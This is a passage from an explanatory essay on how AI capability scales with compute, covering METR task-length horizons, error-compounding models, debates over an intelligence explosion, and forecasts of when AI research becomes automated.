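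This is much slower than one would expect from a single question. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is about 10% after 22 attempts and about 1% after 44.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to the uneven difficulty of a test's questions, as Fogelson and colleagues describe. The easy questions are solved early, so the remaining ones are increasingly those on which each attempt has very little chance. If the chance of success per attempt, $p$, is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions, the share still unsolved after $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$, which is exactly $1/(k+1)$.

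| Attempts per question | Share solved if every question has a 10% chance | Share solved if chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 61% | 90% |
| 99 | 99.997% | 99% |
| 999 | Almost exactly 100% | 99.9% |

In the last column, reducing the unsolved share by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many attempts, even though no question becomes harder and the model never looks further ahead. A curve that resembles the compute needed to search a deeper tree can therefore come entirely from the mix of questions. Test designers rarely choose that mix deliberately, so the same model could have a different curve on another test of the same subject.

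The formula also counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, even if no one can tell which one did. In programming and formal mathematics, a computer can often check each answer. Elsewhere, the gain from extra attempts depends on recognising the best answer.

### Finding one answer in a very large space

Even with a perfect check, repeated attempts help only if each has a reasonable chance of success. A recent result in algebra shows how far learned guidance can raise that chance. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each calculated by a polynomial. A determinant built from the function's rates of change shows whether the function can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials must reverse the whole function.

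By July 2026, work with the AI model Fable had produced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Verifying it means multiplying out the Jacobian determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

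Brute force would be hopeless. A polynomial in three variables with terms up to the fifth degree has 56 coefficients, so three of them have 168. Even if every coefficient could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be $3^{168}$, or about $10^{80}$, candidates, and no computer could check even a tiny share of them. This figure is an illustration, not a count of the candidates Fable considered. Fable's training must have directed it towards promising constructions. As with protein structures, the number of possible answers was a poor guide to the work required.

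The result does not show how the compute needed for such discoveries grows with difficulty. Measuring that would require knowing how much compute went into problems of graded difficulty, including failed attempts. A single success could come from a problem that happened to suit the model, even if similar effort on a hundred other conjectures produced nothing. The result also provides little evidence about questions whose answers take years to check.

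### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. The method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with skilled professionals attempting software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Their average time on successful attempts becomes the length of each task. METR then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

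$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where $s$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% *task-length horizon*.

METR's time horizon differs from a lookahead horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon need not plan two hours ahead. It need not work for two hours either, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR uses "long task" to mean one that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

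*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

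METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. At that rate, the 12-hour estimate from February would reach about 57 hours by November, or 29 hours with a doubling time of seven months. Both figures are within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone, so the trend is much better established than the horizon of any recent model.

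A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, that could have affected the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

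Multiplying the length of tasks a model can complete by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A model that improved steadily would appear to speed up as its horizon rose from two to 30 minutes, even if the returns to compute stayed the same.

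### Task length and compute

The doubling time describes progress per month, but models get both more compute and better training methods every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) separates the two by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their horizons should come mostly from compute.

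In both families, the horizon grew roughly as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.45. Ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times the compute. With that exponent, doubling the horizon every seven months requires the equivalent of 14 times as much compute each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms supplied a factor of about 3.5, which leaves a factor of about 4 for additional compute. Doubling every four months would require a factor of nearly 100 a year, so either training methods have improved much faster recently or the horizon now grows faster with compute.

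The evidence for the exponent is limited, because it comes from 30 data points and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests. The horizons also began to level off for the largest models, perhaps partly because the largest Llama model was trained on no more data than the smaller ones. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation that the power law explained from 91% to 95%, and allowing the exponent to fall as compute increased raised it to 97%. That last curve approaches a maximum task length, which would mean that no amount of compute could exceed it with the same methods, but so few points are weak evidence for such a limit.

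More test-time compute seems to extend the horizon much less reliably. An analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, cited by Fogelson and colleagues, found sharply diminishing returns to spending more on each task. Unlike an exam score, the horizon has no maximum, so a ceiling on the scale can't explain the diminishing returns. One possible reason is that a model stuck on a task often continues with the same mistaken approach.

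### A simple model of errors

Sinha and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why task length might grow as a power of compute. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability $e$, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing it is then $(1-e)^n$. Setting this equal to one half and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}$$

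A model that makes errors on 1% of steps can complete 69 steps half the time. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it can complete 693. Its score on a test of single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.9%, and the "illusion" in the paper's title is that this gain looks negligible.

The training compute needed for longer tasks depends on how quickly errors fall as compute grows. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the error rate is proportional to this loss minus the part that no model could avoid. Under a standard scaling law, halving the remaining loss takes about 90 times as much training compute. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can complete, so each doubling of task length also takes about 90 times as much compute. Since 90 is about $2^{6.5}$, training compute must grow as roughly the 6.5th power of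 task length.

| Task length | Compute if it grows as the 2.2th power (Whitfill and colleagues) | Compute if it grows as the 6.5th power (error model) | Exponential growth, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 21 | 8,100 | 729,000 |
| 10 | 160 | 3 million | $4 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 100 | 25,000 | 10 trillion | $10^{193}$ |

Compute that grows as the 6.5th power of task length rises steeply, but far more slowly than under exponential growth, where each added unit of length would multiply compute by 90. The much lower exponent from Whitfill and colleagues suggests that errors on real tasks fall faster than the loss does. Their estimate addresses the question more directly because it uses task horizons, but the error model shows more clearly which assumptions matter.

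The model assumes a single line of work, so its formula omits the number of alternatives at each step. This favours a low estimate of how fast compute grows. Sinha and colleagues likewise told their language models what to do next. When a task requires finding the right plan, the search could still take exponential compute unless training has taught the language model to guess well. METR's tasks require some planning, but most are short enough that searching for a plan may not take up most of the compute.

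### Errors that depend on one another

METR usually runs each task six times. GPT-5 has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If errors were independent and equally likely on every task of the same length, a model would have about an even chance on each task near its horizon. It would then succeed all six times on only about one task in 64, and fail all six times on about as many.

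The horizon therefore depends largely on which tasks a model knows how to do, not only on how many steps it can take without an error. A model may sometimes succeed at some of the tasks it failed in every trial, since with a 10% chance of success it would fail six times in a row about half the time. More attempts could solve those tasks, but would do little for tasks the model doesn't know how to approach.

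Errors can also make later errors more likely. In the addition experiment, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right when it answered without written reasoning, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake had fallen below half. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower on the hundredth turn than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Earlier mistakes affected larger models just as much, but did not affect reasoning models.

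A rising error rate increases the compute needed for longer tasks, but the growth with length is not necessarily exponential. If the rate rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken, doubling the task length requires a quarter of the initial error rate. That means halving the rate twice, and each halving multiplies compute by 90, so compute grows as the 13th power of length. Compute grows exponentially only if the error rate grows exponentially during the task. If the rate doubled every ten steps, halving the initial rate would add only ten steps to the task, so every further ten steps would multiply compute by 90 again. Compute would grow faster than exponentially, as RussellThor suggests it does for looking further ahead, only if the error rate also rose faster than exponentially.

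### Recovering from mistakes

Most real work allows some mistakes to be corrected, which reduces the compute needed for long tasks. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage. Its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes errors just as often.

If each check independently caught half of the remaining errors, one more check per step would double the number of steps a model could complete, and ten more would multiply it by about a thousand. Test-time compute would then grow only slightly faster than the length of the task. In practice, repeated checks by one model are unlikely to be independent, because the misunderstanding that caused an error may also prevent the model from noticing it. Outside tests, such as running a program, can catch errors that the model would overlook, but only if they cover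 the right behaviour.

### New difficulties in longer tasks

The error model also treats a long task as a short one with more steps, but longer projects may require skills that short ones don't, such as choosing which problem to work on or judging whether an unfamiliar result is any good. This possibility is the closest parallel in this evidence to RussellThor's claim that looking further ahead brings in new factors. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes, with no sign of a sudden increase. However, METR's original tasks all have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of what might make longer projects different.

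METR tested some of these abilities directly in its November update. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at evaluation design. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models as "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar".

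Companies' internal data suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's horizon for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the METR figures from an index of benchmark scores, and the companies may time and grade tasks differently.

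If the gap were constant, with the horizon on internal tasks always one thirty-third as long as on METR's tasks, doubling either horizon would take the same factor of compute. If the gap grew, each doubling on real work would take a larger factor than a doubling on METR's tasks. Naam reports that the gap grew at OpenAI between June and October 2026, but four months of data from one company cannot show whether the compute needed for longer real tasks still follows a power law or has begun to rise faster.

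## Arguments: what forecasters infer about the pace of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress start from computing power that grows exponentially. Its logarithm then rises linearly with time $t$, which makes it easy to calculate how lookahead grows. If the number of options is the same at each step, lookahead grows in proportion to $t$. If the number of options rises linearly with each step, lookahead grows as $t/\log t$, and if it doubles with each step, as $\sqrt{t}$. If each further step squares the number of plans, as it roughly does for agents that must coordinate without sharing information, lookahead grows only as $\log t$.

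Fogelson and colleagues use an estimate that the compute for training leading AI models has grown about fourfold a year, or roughly a millionfold a decade. The table applies this rate to a planner that can examine a million futures today, with depths unrounded so that the slowdown is visible.

| Growth in options or cost | Steps ahead now | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
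| Constant: 2 options at each step | 19.9 | 39.9 | 59.8 | 79.7 |
| Rising linearly: 2, 3, 4, … | 8.4 | 13.9 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Doubling: 2, 4, 8, … | 5.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Doubly exponential cost | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

If RussellThor is right and options rise linearly, progress slows so gradually that a forecaster with ten years of data might not notice. If the compute required instead grows doubly exponentially, progress slows much sooner, from 1.0 step in the first decade to 0.4 in the third.

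These figures assume that compute keeps growing exponentially and that the planner's method stays the same. If compute grew only as a fixed power of time $t$, lookahead would grow as $\log t$ even with only two options at every step. A lasting slowdown in investment or chip production could therefore slow the growth of lookahead more than an increase in the number of options would.

### The case against an intelligence explosion

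In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In early 2018, a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, used chess to dispute this. Chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence $I$. The post assumes that intelligence then grows at the rate

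$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k \log I$$

where $k$ is a constant. In the long run, $I$ grows roughly as $t \log t$, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between time 100 and time 1,000, for example, $t \log t$ grows 15-fold.

The result depends on an assumption that chess does not test, which is that design work adds to intelligence instead of multiplying it. A better algorithm often makes a computer more efficient by some percentage, however powerful the computer already is. If design work raises intelligence by a percentage in the same way, the equation becomes

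$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I \log I$$

and intelligence grows faster than exponentially, because $\log I$ itself grows exponentially. Design skill still has logarithmic returns in this version. Logarithmic returns in chess are therefore compatible with both an explosion and almost linear growth.

The August 2026 LessWrong essay that treats intelligence as the logarithm of compute tries to quantify the case for slow progress. It estimates that each tenfold increase in *effective compute* adds about 50 IQ points. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the essay estimates that it grows about tenfold a year. Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would then take 18 tenfold increases, or about two decades at the current rate.

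The essay gives reasons to doubt that this rate could last so long. By its rough estimates, hardware could improve by a factor of about $10^5$ before reaching a physical limit on heat, and algorithms by perhaps another $10^5$. The remaining factor of $10^8$ would have to come from using far more energy and materials.

All of these numbers are very uncertain. The author gives a range of 25 to 100 IQ points for each tenfold increase, so the 18 increases could be anywhere from 9 to 36. One set of unpublished IQ questions showed models improving by only 15 to 20 points a year, which the author considers too low because AI systems are much better at some kinds of question than others. More fundamentally, IQ describes a person's position among other people. A score of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, and there is no population to calibrate it against.

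Slow growth in IQ is not reassuring, even by the essay's own estimates. Its author expects a system 100 points ahead of its opponent to win reliably if it can choose the type of contest, and at the current rate AI systems would gain 100 points in two years.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reaches a stronger conclusion, that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. It bases this on arguments about chaos and search. In a simple chaotic equation, measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extended the useful forecast from 49 seconds to 74. The paper also describes a test that repeatedly doubled the chess engine Stockfish's search limit on 100 middlegame positions, up to about 17 billion positions per search. Beyond roughly half a million positions, each doubling changed the engine's choice of move only about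 5% of the time.

That 5% stayed roughly constant over the rest of the range, so the test does not show that each doubling helped less than the one before. The experiment also did not measure how much better the new moves were. The inference from chess engines to machines in general is even weaker, because Stockfish already plays far better than any person at the search sizes where its choices rarely change.

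If an AI system consists of a search guided by one evaluation model, and its developers keep improving that model with feedback from the search, RussellThor expects steady progress without a sudden take-off. A jump could still come from a new kind of model with better returns to compute. RussellThor thinks current designs are far from the best possible, and that regulators should therefore worry more about new designs than about the amount of training compute.

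The steady-progress claim is plausible for a fixed design, but the feedback could still accelerate progress. A commenter on RussellThor's post pointed out that finding a better strategy may take exponentially more compute, but remembering it saves that compute every time the problem recurs. AlphaZero's training works this way, but its returns were still roughly logarithmic in experiments such as Jones's, so stored knowledge does not guarantee acceleration.

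### Better methods, small advantages and the choice of scale

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the sceptical argument the "intelligence fizzle". If $w$ units of thinking improve a mind by only $\log w$, reinvesting that improvement adds almost nothing. A mind with a million units of work would gain about 14. A second round with 1,000,014 units would also gain about 14, which is about a millionth more than the first gain. Yudkowsky rejects this argument, citing evidence from human evolution.

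Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky argues that if every equal gain in intelligence required ten times the hardware, the path from early hominids to modern humans should have required much larger brains. Evolution also does not seem to have taken ten times as long for each successive improvement. Most of the difference in intelligence probably came from better "algorithms" in the brain.

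Yudkowsky adds that these better algorithms seem to have made larger brains more worthwhile, since hominid brains grew when they could have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. A better AI algorithm might likewise increase the returns to hardware.

This is good evidence against the claim that large gains in ability always require exponentially more hardware. It is weaker evidence about how fast an AI could improve itself, because nobody has a scale on which to measure equal gains in hominid intelligence, and the time evolution needed is a poor guide to the time engineers need. Yudkowsky also considers whether much of the human advantage came from language, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. A gain of that kind might happen only once, though he doubts that humans have already made all such gains.

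Computer chess and protein prediction support the part of Yudkowsky's argument about algorithms. Better pruning greatly reduced the compute that chess engines needed to search each further ply, and AlphaFold far outperformed the trend from generating more candidate structures with an older method. A forecast that extrapolates from one method's returns will therefore be too low if developers keep finding better methods. But finding them takes research, which may also have diminishing returns.

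Another reply is that small advantages can decide contests, even though logarithmic returns limit how quickly a system's rating rises. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* estimates that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games. That corresponds to a lead of 70 to 147 Elo points. The paper also says a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its competitors could dominate trading.

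The choice of scale can also make returns appear to diminish. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues against an intelligence explosion by comparing spending on AI research with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Annual spending rose from \$52 billion in 2020 to a projected \$250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain in the top score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

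No score can exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached it. A rise from 50% to 66% removes about a third of a model's errors, and so does a rise from 88% to 92%. The spending figures show that progress became more expensive in dollars, but they are little help in judging whether the improvements became less valuable. A measure without a ceiling is more useful for that.

### Whether long-term planning favours AI less

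Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, argued in a 2022 essay that superhuman AI would have a smaller advantage over people in long-term planning than in short tasks. The world is complex and chaotic, so beyond some horizon, extra ability to process information improves a plan less and less. People could then use AI systems for short tasks, keep the long-term decisions for themselves, and still compete with an AI that pursued its own long-term plans.

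One objection is that some things are predictable very far ahead. Astronomers can estimate that the sun has seven or eight billion years left, although nobody can forecast next month's weather. How far ahead a planner can usefully look depends on what it needs to predict. A company building a power station needs to know roughly how much electricity people will use, but not which days will be hot.

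Critics also argue that a planner may need to look only slightly further ahead than its rival. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might choose a much better time to attack. A more accurate forecast over the same period can also be very valuable, as in financial trading.

Another criticism is that if extra ability hardly improves long-term plans, as Barak and Edelman argue, then differences between people should hardly matter either, yet some people and organisations seem to plan much better than others. Barak and Edelman could answer that the benefit levels off near the human level, but that would be a separate claim about where the limits lie, and human performance is not obviously close to them.

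The rate at which compute requirements grow with lookahead only partly supports Barak and Edelman's conclusion. If the compute needed rises faster than exponentially, a planner with much more compute gains fewer extra steps than it would in chess, but it still gains some. Their conclusion is strongest where lookahead has a hard limit, as Lorenz argued for weather. Even then, a planner that reacts faster to new information can gain an advantage without forecasting any further ahead.

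### When a larger budget keeps its lead

Fogelson and colleagues proved a theorem about when such leads eventually disappear. They compare a developer whose compute spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays the same. Better chips and algorithms help both, so their effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. After $t$ years, the larger spender has $b^t C_0$ and the smaller one has $a^t C_0$, where $b$ is greater than $a$.

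Let $P(C)$ be performance with effective compute $C$. The lead shrinks to zero if $P$ has an upper limit, since both developers approach the same maximum. If $P$ has no limit, the lead shrinks to zero only if

$$\frac{P(C)}{\log \log C} \to 0$$

Performance must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The theorem assumes that performance changes smoothly and never falls as compute grows. If performance has no upper limit, the theorem also assumes that its rate of growth relative to $\log\log C$ eventually only rises, only falls or stays constant.

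The double logarithm appears because a single logarithm does not remove an exponential lead. After many years, the logarithms of the two amounts of compute are close to $t \log b$ and $t \log a$. Their difference keeps growing, but their ratio approaches $\log b / \log a$. Taking logarithms again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so performance that grows exactly as $\log\log C$ leaves a constant lead. If performance grows more slowly than that, the lead shrinks toward zero.

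Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each year better chips multiply effective compute by about 1.36, better algorithms by 2.8, and the leading developers' extra spending by 3. The smaller developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year from chips and algorithms alone, and the larger one's grows 11.4-fold with the extra spending. The table applies these rates to the four kinds of growth in lookahead, assuming that both developers start with the same compute.

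| Growth in options or cost | Larger spender's lead in steps | Larger spender's lookahead in the long run, relative to the smaller one's |
|---|---|---|
| Constant options | Widens in proportion to time | 1.8 times |
| Linearly rising options | Widens slightly more slowly | Approaches 1.8 times |
| Doubling options | Widens as the square root of time | 1.35 times |
| Doubly exponential cost | Settles at about 0.9 steps | Approaches the same length |

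The lead does not vanish in any of these cases, so RussellThor's argument implies slower progress for everyone, but not that small developers catch up in lookahead. They would catch up if lookahead had a ceiling. For example, if Lorenz's limit for weather is correct, two forecasting centres would both approach it, even if one always had more compute.

A planner that always looks further ahead than its rival won't necessarily keep getting better results. If each further step of lookahead improves decisions much less than the step before, the two could end up making almost equally good decisions even though one looks much further ahead. In a winner-take-all contest, however, even a tiny lead can win the whole prize.

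The theorem describes only the long run. When performance has a ceiling, the lead usually grows before it shrinks, and it could keep growing for many years. The smaller developer also depends on access to better algorithms, so it catches up more slowly if the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

### How current forecasts treat returns to compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes logarithmic returns to training compute in its model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) measures ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In this model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points, and better software adds more points each year.

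The group then assumes that usefulness rises roughly exponentially with the index. AI companies' revenue, for example, has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The exponential of a logarithm is a power law, so the model has logarithmic returns in measured ability and power-law returns in revenue. The same progress therefore looks much faster in revenue than on the index, just as it looks much faster in Bradley-Terry strength than in Elo.

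The group's preferred measure is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 (a 100% speed-up). Kokotajlo expected the speed-up to double every five months and an automated coder to require an uplift of 20 (a 1,900% speed-up). That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

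If returns worsened so that each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the 4.2 doublings would take 25 months instead of 21, moving the date to September 2028. That four-month delay is much smaller than the disagreement among the forecasters. Taking all the evidence into account, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

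The group previously relied on METR's task-length horizon. It reduced that measure's role partly because people strongly disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially on the scale of effective compute, and the forecast dates depend heavily on the answer. It is also unclear what task length an automated coder would need to handle.

In November 2026, new evidence about the pace of research changed these forecasts much more than any argument about search. METR had spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR estimated that the company's models had gained points on an internal index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about how hard the tests were gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain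 the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

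Most of the group's simple methods extend recent trends. One extends the pace at which AI has improved at choosing research directions and gives a date in 2027. Another extends companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their staff and gives mid-2028. Neither includes further acceleration from automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

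The group has also revised its forecast in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point. Changed assumptions about AI's contribution to research have therefore shifted the group's forecasts substantially in both directions within a year, while the assumption of logarithmic returns to training compute has not changed.

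### Where worsening returns would matter most

Returns to research effort matter more for what happens after AI automates research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, summarise them as $r$, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, more efficient software means a larger research workforce. Progress then speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

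Chan and colleagues report central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed that high and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The evidence on other constraints is mixed. This acceleration may be impossible if useful experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

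A constant $r$ means that efficiency grows as a power of research effort. With logarithmic returns, $r$ would fall steadily. Suppose that every doubling of effort adds one unit of efficiency. Going from one unit to two is a full doubling, so $r$ is 1, but going from ten units to eleven is only 0.14 of a doubling, so $r$ is 0.14. Self-improvement would eventually slow down under these returns, which are close to the scenario in the Princeton post.

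Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of returns to research. Efficiency returns measure how quickly research reduces the compute needed to run automated researchers. Capability returns measure how quickly it removes the limits set by tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli shows that, with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to be above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both ranges are wide and extend below 1. Acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

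RussellThor's argument applies most directly to capability, since longer research projects might involve difficulties that short ones lack. Capability returns would have to fall about 70% from the central estimate to drop below 1, while efficiency returns would have to fall only about 7%. Ordinary diminishing returns in the search for better algorithms could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion even if longer projects were no harder than expected.

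Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, more than learning all the other inputs combined would. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.
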